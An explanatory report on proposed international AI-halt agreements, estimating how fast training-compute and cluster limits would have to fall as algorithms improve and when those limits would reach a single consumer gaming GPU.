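# What happens when a falling AI compute limit reaches personal computers

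## Training-compute limits and why a halt would keep lowering them

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Several proposals for a worldwide halt on advanced AI would cap it at a fixed number of operations per model and have inspectors monitor the data centers where large training runs take place. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less calculation, so the cap would have to fall as methods improve to keep ability at a given level. If it fell far enough, people could exceed it with their home computers, and enforcing it would mean monitoring those computers too.

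Much of the detailed work on such a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its researchers have acknowledged the problem in their papers.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips process huge quantities of data and adjust the parameters in small steps to improve the outputs. Inference is running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

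Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) to train, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A single cluster of a few GPUs can then run the same model. A ban on training therefore has to cover a fairly small number of very large installations, while a ban on using an existing model would have to cover every machine able to run it. Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because a government could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

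Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each operation is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Engineers also rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The total equals the number of chips, times the rated speed of each, times the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. A small group of chips can therefore match the total of a large one if it runs for long enough.

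### Why a halt would count operations

Governments worried about dangerous AI would presumably rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, and so would MIRI's researchers. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. Authorities can use training compute as a stand-in because developers can estimate it before a run starts and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks cost and, roughly, ability. With methods and data held constant, more training compute tends to produce a more capable model.

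That condition matters because a model that learns from better data with better methods can outperform one that used more FLOP. Developers can also add ability after the main training run, through further training or by letting the model work longer on each question, and researchers understand the effect of that extra computation less well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That scrutiny can catch the filter's errors, but a halt has no later stage of review because the threshold alone determines whether training is legal.

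MIRI concedes that no one knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. It describes its choice of training-compute limit as a gamble that the limit is low enough to prevent such training with the methods and data available when the halt begins.

### From a falling ceiling to a draft agreement

The idea of lowering the cap over time appeared in print by March 2023. An open letter that month asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and said governments should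 "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms."

Yudkowsky did not say where the limit should start, how fast it should fall or how low it should go. He also wrote "Track all GPUs sold," without distinguishing data-center chips from the graphics cards in gaming computers, although the clusters he wanted to shut down were large.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) put a moratorium into treaty form, borrowing principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI followed with its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written article by article for a coalition led by the United States and China.

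Barnett builds on that draft and simplifies it to a few core rules. In this version, states would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. They would move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers and check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training or tampers with the monitoring equipment. They would track chip production so that new chips go only to those data centers. They would also restrict research that undermines the other rules, such as work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes it easier to train one model across scattered sites. Each state would apply these rules at home and accept international verification, since few governments would hold back for long if they suspected a rival was continuing in secret.

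This regime would let people keep using existing models, but it has to prevent the training of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett defines that term broadly, to cover any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, give substantial help in developing such a model, or be modified to do either. A system that only speeds up AI research may need less compute than a superintelligence, so the cap has to be low enough to exclude that system too.

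### Two limits

The regime depends on two limits. The training limit is the most compute that anyone may use to train one model, wherever the chips are, including in a monitored data center. The cluster limit is the largest group of AI chips that anyone may hold outside a monitored data center. A company with a hundred data-center chips in an undeclared warehouse breaks the cluster limit even if it never trains a model.

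Inspectors cannot count operations on hardware they cannot see, which is why the cluster limit exists. It restricts the speed of unmonitored hardware, so that an illegal training run there would take impractically long. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, that is, at the combined speed of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. For training itself the draft has three thresholds, and the authors chose them with those sixteen chips in mind:

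| Threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training runs | 2 years |

The times are calculated on the assumption that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their theoretical speed, so that sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with that many undeclared chips could reach the lowest threshold in about a week, but would need two years of uninterrupted running to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations.

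The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was already strict by the standards of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. They set it this low partly because they imagined the agreement taking effect a year or two later, when better methods would have made a 10²⁴ FLOP model more capable.

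The draft also defines a cluster more broadly than the phrase "AI chips" suggests. Chips count together if they share a location, are linked by fast connections, or are networked to work on the same task. There is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so Scher and colleagues add up the speed of any chips that could be configured to train or run AI. A gaming card falls outside the rule because it is so much slower than sixteen H100s, and they remark that nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old consoles. The draft does not exempt consumer hardware, so a low enough limit would cover it.

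Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, suggest a tighter figure in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, and add that the period in which building AI takes enormous computing power "won't last forever."

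### How better methods lower both

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, due to better methods or data. Estimates of its speed differ widely, but its effect on the two limits is the same at any speed.

Suppose a ban limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dangerous model takes just over that to train. If researchers then find methods ten times as efficient, the same model will take just over 10²³ FLOP, and the authorities will have to cut the limit to 10²³ to keep it out of reach.

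That deals with the monitored data centers. Outside them, sixteen H100s that needed two years to reach the old limit can reach the new one in 73 days. To restore the two-year barrier, the authorities must also cut the cluster limit tenfold, to 1.6 H100-equivalents. After another tenfold gain, the cluster limit would have to be 0.16, a fraction of one data-center chip. Accepting a barrier shorter than two years would only postpone the cut.

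Scher and colleagues also write that the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks as fast as the compute needed for a given ability. If the trend continues, they write, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. Barnett similarly writes that if algorithmic progress goes on unchecked, governing AI through compute will probably stop being workable at some point, for example when someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer GPU, the kind of graphics card sold for home computers. Barnett gives no date for this and does not propose to police graphics cards. Both limits could stay where they are if methods stopped improving, and the argument for restricting research starts from this point.

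Barnett also classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. People do not forget a better training method once they have learned it, so any cut to the compute limit that offsets such a method would have to stay in force as long as the halt did.

Distributed training, which spreads a single run over many separate groups of chips, affects only the cluster limit. The run can use just as many operations in total, but each group can be small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett's possible responses include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and, if that fails, lowering the cluster limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already listed distributed training and algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Their approach exempted facilities too small to support a large training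 run, and both developments mean that inspectors can safely ignore fewer facilities.

### How the draft lets the limits change

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted allows both the training thresholds and the cluster limit to be revised. A Coalition Technical Body, which would run the system from day to day, proposes changes through its Director-General. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change either limit immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto, so either could prevent an emergency cut from lasting longer.

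The articles on training and on chips set no timetable or formula for lowering the limits. This makes the draft looser than Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, which assumed the limits would fall steadily. Each cut would be a separate political decision, and the Council could also raise the limits. Part of the evidence would come from the monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, from which officials could learn how much ability a given amount of compute produced and whether illicit research was making training more efficient.

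Scher and colleagues expect that the cluster limit might have to drop below sixteen H100-equivalents, for example to eight. They think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think finding one with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. They chose sixteen partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible, and MIRI concedes that even clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably. The first reduction would therefore apply to groups of chips that inspectors already had trouble finding.

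## How fast the limit would have to fall

The faster training methods improve, the faster officials would have to cut the training and cluster limits. Published estimates of the rate of improvement run from less than 2× to about 60× a year, where 3× means the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A training limit starting at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years at 3×, and in about eighteen months at 20×.

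The high estimates all come from years in which companies could train ever larger models. A halt would end that growth, and experiments on small models suggest methods would then improve more slowly. Better data and AI systems that do research could offset some of the slowdown.

### How researchers measure the fall

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer models took to reach the same score on a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" because part of the gain comes from better training data.

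The comparison is difficult in practice because companies often keep their training compute secret, and a test stops being useful once most models do well on it. Researchers have to work with estimated compute for a limited set of models, which they do in two main ways.

In the simpler method, the researcher picks a level of ability and lists the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Plotting their compute against their release dates gives a line whose slope is the yearly fall in the compute needed. The researcher then repeats this for other levels of ability and averages the slopes. The method needs few assumptions, but each line may be based on only a handful of models.

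The other way is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 38 tests into a single ability score, C, for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the rate at which ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe, so that b stayed the same within each family. With k fixed, they could work out b for the other models. Among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

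Everything here depends on k, which comes from just twelve models in three families. Separately, the families give 4×, 5× and 20× a year. If k is small, extra compute explains less of the improvement in models and better methods explain more. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

### Catching up with the frontier

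Progress at the frontier and catch-up need to be measured separately. Progress at the frontier is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Catch-up is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Catch-up tends to be faster, partly because later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability using about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

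Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The top models at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much of it as those at the start. Below the frontier, the least compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

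A compute limit is meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach, so the relevant speed is catch-up. The exception is an ability that no model has yet. If a halt starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can distill one, and the compute needed to train the first may fall more slowly than the catch-up figures imply. Catch-up still applies in full to abilities up to the level of existing models, because the halt would leave those models in use.

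Officials would also have to base the limit on the most efficient developer, because the average developer's efficiency is a poor guide to what is possible. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.5 over the period they studied. Much of the remaining improvement came from techniques private to one company or particular to one model, and two models from the same company could differ 40-fold in efficiency. If private techniques leaked after a halt began, many more people could train a given model under the limit, even without new inventions.

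### The main estimates

MIRI's draft assumes a fall of 3× a year. Anson Ho and colleagues got the same result in the best-known study, published in 2024. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they looked at 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval is roughly 2× to 6× a year, the same range given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

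This estimate is best read as historical, because it stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It leaves out the later training that has since produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With updated data, the confidence interval widens to between 1.5× and 64×. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

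*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025) gives a much higher figure. In it, Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, fitted trend lines to the compute used by the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The median line fell 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted most fell about 60× a year, which means the compute needed halved every two months. Scher checked this against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the older, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expected a 20× fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

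The interval is that wide because there is little data. One of Scher's trend lines falls 30,000× a year. Epoch AI illustrates how such numbers arise with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold improvement every month for a year would give 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Errors in estimated compute also push the result up, because the method selects whichever model seems to have used the least. Developers also tune newer models to do well on popular tests, so part of the measured gain may not carry over to other work.

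Two other objections matter less for a compute limit. Scher counts gains from distillation, which some researchers exclude because those gains depend on a larger model. But anyone training a model in secret could use any larger model available. Scher also tests reasoning models at their highest setting, where they make up for less training by running longer. Running longer uses more compute, but a limit on training would not restrict that.

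Ho returned to the question in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, with a best guess of 10× a year across all stages of training and an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgment based on the published estimates, and Ho jokes that it might change from day to day. The essay also includes a comparison that gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard test. Ho also finds the 10× figure strange over a longer period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. There is also too little public data on compute in the later stages of training to measure progress there.

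| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall | Range given | 10²⁴ FLOP limit after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study led by Ho | Models from 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model, three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI essay | Judgment from published estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10²² |
| Scher, for MIRI | Models from 2023–2025, plus judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

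The ranges overlap too much to tell from the data which central figure is right, but the choice has large consequences. If officials cut the limit 3× a year and the true rate was 10×, the limit would be about eleven times too high after two years.

Some researchers think even 3× a year is too fast. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for the original in 2019. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 of that 600-fold saving over seven years to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to running the hardware better, which leaves 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for data. Only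 these last two reduce the number of operations, and together they come to about 1.7× a year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold over the same years. They attribute all of it to algorithmic progress, which gives about 2.5× a year.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found less change than the high estimates imply. They used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a model could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, the estimates from earlier models still held for later ones, but in mathematics the achievable score kept rising.

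### Whether a halt would slow it

The strongest reason to expect a slower fall under a halt comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had found between 2012 and 2023. They trained their own models at a range of sizes, using old and new methods, instead of comparing models that companies had released.

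Most of the tested inventions, such as newer ways of encoding word order and stabilizing training, did little. Together they raised efficiency less than tenfold, and by about as much in larger runs as in smaller ones. The big exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the size of the run. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A revised version gives 7.9 and 29.

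Historical estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore include gains that come from larger training runs rather than new inventions. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times as much compute at the scale of 2025 as it did at the scale of 2018, and nobody invents anything in between. The usual methods would still record a tenfold improvement over those years, because developers were using the same invention in larger and larger runs. If a halt stopped runs from growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too.

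When Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the largest training runs of 2023, they get a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1× a year. The Transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between bigger models and more data account for a factor of about 1,300. The paper's first version gave 2.23× a year, based on an extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than they would expect from a decade of hardware improvements.

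*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to a world where compute is capped. On the first version's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, doubling every 7 months (about 3.3× a year). If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months (about 1.9× a year). Almost all of that slower growth comes from the Transformer, so the rate would be much lower without another invention of that size. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap would work better than MIRI's assumption of 3× implies.

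The effect could strengthen as the limit fell. Each cut would shrink the largest permitted training run, and methods whose advantage depends on scale would save less compute in a smaller run.

But this argument relies on a very long extrapolation. The Transformers in the study had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The training runs ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so a figure for 10²³ FLOP is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run and six beyond the largest LSTM run. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the slopes of the two curves by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also say that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM. Their experiments cover inventions up to 2023 and leave out the later training that produced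 reasoning models.

Forethought also notes that the finding could support the opposite conclusion. If different inventions become useful at different scales, the past rate is weak evidence about the future rate, and researchers may find far more inventions at some scales than at others. The draft's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times the compute of the largest run in these experiments.

A separate experiment supports a slow rate for small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Efficiency rose 1.57× a year. A limit falling at that rate would take ten years to fall a hundredfold.

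### Data, existing models and automated research

Patel and Han also found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reached a similar view of the field as a whole, but saw signs that new designs and training methods had begun to contribute more. Progress on data could continue under a halt because cleaning and selecting data does not require ever larger training runs. Better data may help small models most, because they have less capacity to spare for poor material. Researchers barred from large runs would have good reason to work on data.

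This kind of gain has a ceiling, because most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can gain only so much by filtering a fixed stock of text. Existing AI models could raise that ceiling by generating new training material. Neither Patel and Han nor Gundlach and colleagues tested such synthetic data, or distillation from stronger models. Their low rates therefore leave out a source of progress that would remain available during a halt, since the models that could act as teachers would still be running. This is the main reason not to plan a limit around 1.6× or 2× a year.

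AI systems that do research could speed up the fall further. Cunningham and colleagues calculated when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in training compute or human staff, which is close to the situation under a halt. They found that each one-point rise in ability on an Epoch AI index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Below that threshold, AI would still speed up research, but the speed-up would not sustain itself. They estimate that the productivity gain per point has been roughly 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and is rising. They also report that AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

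In the Epoch AI essay, Ho thinks a shortage of compute for experiments would probably hold such systems back, partly because ideas that work in small runs often fail in large ones. Under a falling limit, though, small runs would be the ones that mattered. Patel and Han's runs each used at most a thousandth of 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement would require a developer to report. They relay a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the past improvement in data is the kind of thing automated researchers could find by trial and error. If the only limit were on compute, automated researchers could run any number of such trials.

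Barnett expects governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. He warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

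## When the limit reaches a gaming computer: a worked calculation

A falling limit would reach gaming computers before other home machines, because their graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic as data-center chips. A training limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a computer with one RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, in about 5.4 years if methods improve 3× a year, 2.6 years at 10× and 1.4 years at 60×.

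These figures are counted from the day the limit takes effect. They are not forecasts, because they hold only if methods keep improving at the same rate and officials cut the limit to match.

### What one card can do in a year

Nvidia lists a peak speed of 209.5 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. (The same table has a figure twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, but training can rarely use that shortcut.) No card runs at its peak all the time, since it spends part of each second waiting for data. At 40% of the peak, a year of uninterrupted running comes to

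209.5 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

This amount of computation is one card-year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 380 card-years, which would take one card about 380 years, or 380 cards about a year.

The 40% figure is an assumption and is probably low. In tests by Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), *LLMQ*, a program for training language models on gaming cards, ran single cards at 55% to 85% of their peak. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image model that trained for 149 hours on one RTX 4090, the previous top card, at about 84 trillion operations a second. The calculation here uses that same speed for the RTX 5090, which is newer and faster.

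The best evidence on the RTX 5090 itself comes from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which reports a full training run of a two-billion-parameter language model, first on 24 of the cards and then on 96. Each card averaged 238 trillion operations a second in the smaller group and 192 trillion in the larger one, where the cards spent more time exchanging results. Both speeds are more than twice the assumed 84 trillion, mainly because the cards ran much closer to their peak. The smaller group reached about 73% of the peak for the mix of number formats it used. The team also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made training 1.36 times as fast in its tests. MIRI's draft agreement counts an 8-bit operation in full, so the extra operations per second would count toward the limit. At 238 trillion operations a second, 10²⁴ FLOP would take only about 133 card-years.

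By these figures the whole run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft's reporting threshold for developers. The computing cost about $6,900, not counting experiments, failed runs or salaries. The resulting model is small and roughly as good as one Alibaba released in 2024, and hardly anyone would call it dangerous. But people are already using gaming cards for training runs that the draft would regulate.

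### The crossing date

Let L be the limit on the first day, C the card's yearly output and r the factor by which methods improve each year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, officials have to lower the limit to L/rᵗ after t years. Cards may also get faster. If their speed grows by a factor of h each year, the top card after t years can do C × hᵗ operations in a year. The limit meets one card-year when the two are equal:

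L / rᵗ = C × hᵗ

Solving for t gives

t = ln(L/C) / (ln r + ln h)

With L = 10²⁴ and C = 2.6 × 10²¹, the top of the fraction is ln(380), or about 5.9. If cards stop getting faster, h is 1 and ln h is zero, so at r = 3 the bottom is 1.1, which gives the 5.4 years.

| Yearly improvement in methods (r) | Years until the limit meets one card-year, card speed fixed (h = 1) | The same, with cards 1.28× faster each year |
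|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (experiments with small runs) | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| 3× (MIRI's draft) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 10× (Epoch AI essay) | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 60× (highest estimate) | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Because the calculation uses logarithms, errors in the card's speed change the date fairly little. If the card is twice as fast as assumed, the crossing comes about seven and a half months sooner at 3× a year and two months sooner at 60×. Using the 238 trillion operations a second that Luo's team measured, instead of the assumed 84 trillion, shortens the 5.4-year estimate to 4.5 years and the 2.6-year estimate to 2.1. The choice of r matters much more, and researchers disagree about r more than about any of the other numbers.

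A constant r is a strong assumption. Methods would have to improve 380-fold to lower the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to one card-year on their own. Measured gains range from about 40-fold over seven years in Byrnes's breakdown to nearly 8,000-fold over two and a half years on MMLU-Pro. If progress slows under a halt, as the experiments with small runs suggest it might, the limit could take more than a decade to reach one card-year.

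### If gaming cards keep getting faster

The figure of 1.28 for h comes from three generations of top gaming cards. Nvidia gives dense BF16 speeds of 71.2 trillion operations a second for the RTX 3090, 165.2 trillion for the RTX 4090 and 209.5 trillion for the RTX 5090. The first went on sale in September 2020 and the last in January 2025. Speed therefore grew 2.94-fold in about 4.35 years, and

h = 2.94^(1/4.35) ≈ 1.28.

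Faster cards make the most difference when methods improve slowly. They bring the crossing forward by almost five years if methods improve 1.57× a year, by one year at 3×, and by a month at 60×.

But the past average may overstate future growth. Speed rose 2.3-fold between the first two cards, but the next step added only 27%. Nvidia has released a new generation about every two years for a decade, according to TweakTown's *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (2026), and several leakers now expect the next one in 2028. *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes the delay to the company's focus on data-center products. If the leakers are right, the speed of the top gaming card will not have increased for about three years.

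A halt could also hold h down. Scher and colleagues would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips, and they give research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently as an example of what officials might need to add to the list. Even if these restrictions worked completely, h would only fall to 1, because people would keep the cards they already had.

### The gap between the limit and the danger

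The formula treats the limit as exactly the compute needed for a dangerous model. Nobody knows how much compute that is, and an estimate that is too high or too low changes the date.

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁵ FLOP to train with the methods available when the halt begins. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP then has a tenfold margin, so officials could leave it unchanged until methods had improved tenfold. That takes 2.1 years if methods improve 3× a year, one year at 10× and about seven months at 60×. The crossing would come later by the same amount. If a dangerous model needs only 10²³ FLOP, the limit is ten times too high from the start, and one card could train such a model sooner than the table shows, again by the same amount.

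Published limits on training compute differ by up to a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set such a limit. MIRI's is the lowest at 10²⁴ FLOP, one is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. A limit that started at 10²⁷ FLOP would take 11.7 years to fall to what one card can compute in a year if it were divided by 3 each year, or 5.6 years if it were divided by 10. But a higher limit also permits more training, so the extra time is an advantage only if no dangerous model can be trained under that limit.

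At the other extreme, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP proposed by Miotti and Wasil. An RTX 5090 would pass that in four and a half months at the assumed speed, so the threshold would cover gaming computers as soon as it took effect. But it does not seem to have been meant as a ban. Their policy plan, *Taking control* (2023), recommends a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and would only regulate development in a band below that.

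MIRI's draft also has lower thresholds, which would reach homes before the ban on new training did. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP, or 38 card-years. Reporting starts at 10²² FLOP, or less than four card-years. If officials lowered the reporting threshold at the same rate as the others, it would fall to one card-year in 1.2 years at 3× a year, or in seven months at 10×. Above that threshold, Scher and colleagues require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training site. They wrote this rule for data centers, and it is hard to see how it could work in a home.

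### How long someone is willing to wait

The one-year training period is also arbitrary. Someone who ran a card for two years could perform twice as many operations, which would bring the crossing forward by seven and a half months at 3× a year and by less at faster rates.

Very long runs make little sense when methods are improving quickly. If methods improve 10× a year, a person facing a two-year run could wait a year, then use the new methods to finish in about ten weeks. At 3× a year, waiting helps less, and a run of about a year is reasonable. In either case, the crossing date is when a year-long run could begin, so the model would be finished up to a year after that date.

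The card would also have to run day and night. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts, so it would use about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, not counting the rest of the computer. Luo's team estimated that one card costs about 31 cents an hour, including hardware and electricity, or about $2,700 a year. A determined group could afford that, though it is a lot to spend on a hobby.

### Memory

The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100. Training takes much more memory than running a finished model because the computer has to store extra numbers for every parameter. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 12 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the latest adjustment to it and eight for a record of earlier adjustments. At that rate, 2.7 billion parameters would fill the 32 GB, leaving no room for intermediate results.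 In the speed tests for *Quartet II* (2026), the largest model that fitted on one RTX 5090 had 1.1 billion parameters.

Whether this would delay the crossing depends on how large a model one card-year can train. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and each token takes about six operations per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes about 120 × N² operations. One card-year is enough to train a model with about 4.7 billion parameters, which needs about 56 GB of memory.

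That is too much for the card, but a program can keep most of the numbers in the PC's ordinary memory and send them to the card as needed. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a model with seven billion parameters this way on a mid-range card with only 16 GB. The training used 54 GB of ordinary memory, which they describe as about the limit for a high-end gaming PC. The card still ran at 70% of its peak, so moving the data back and forth didn't slow it much.

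The method can train much larger models on a server. Yuan's team trained models of up to 120 billion parameters using one data-center GPU and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same result and concludes that the computer's memory, rather than the GPU's, determines how large a model one machine can train.

Limited memory could still prevent home training if a dangerous model had to be large. By the same rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model with about 90 billion parameters, which needs 1.1 terabytes of memory. The calculation assumes that as methods improve, the model shrinks along with the compute. If better methods mostly reduced the amount of data needed instead, a gaming computer might be able to do enough operations long before it could hold the model. Memory on the top gaming card has also grown slowly, from 24 GB on the RTX 3090 to 32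 GB on the RTX 5090, while speed almost tripled.

### From a rack of cards to a laptop

So far the calculation has concerned the training limit. The cluster limit would reach gaming cards by a different route.

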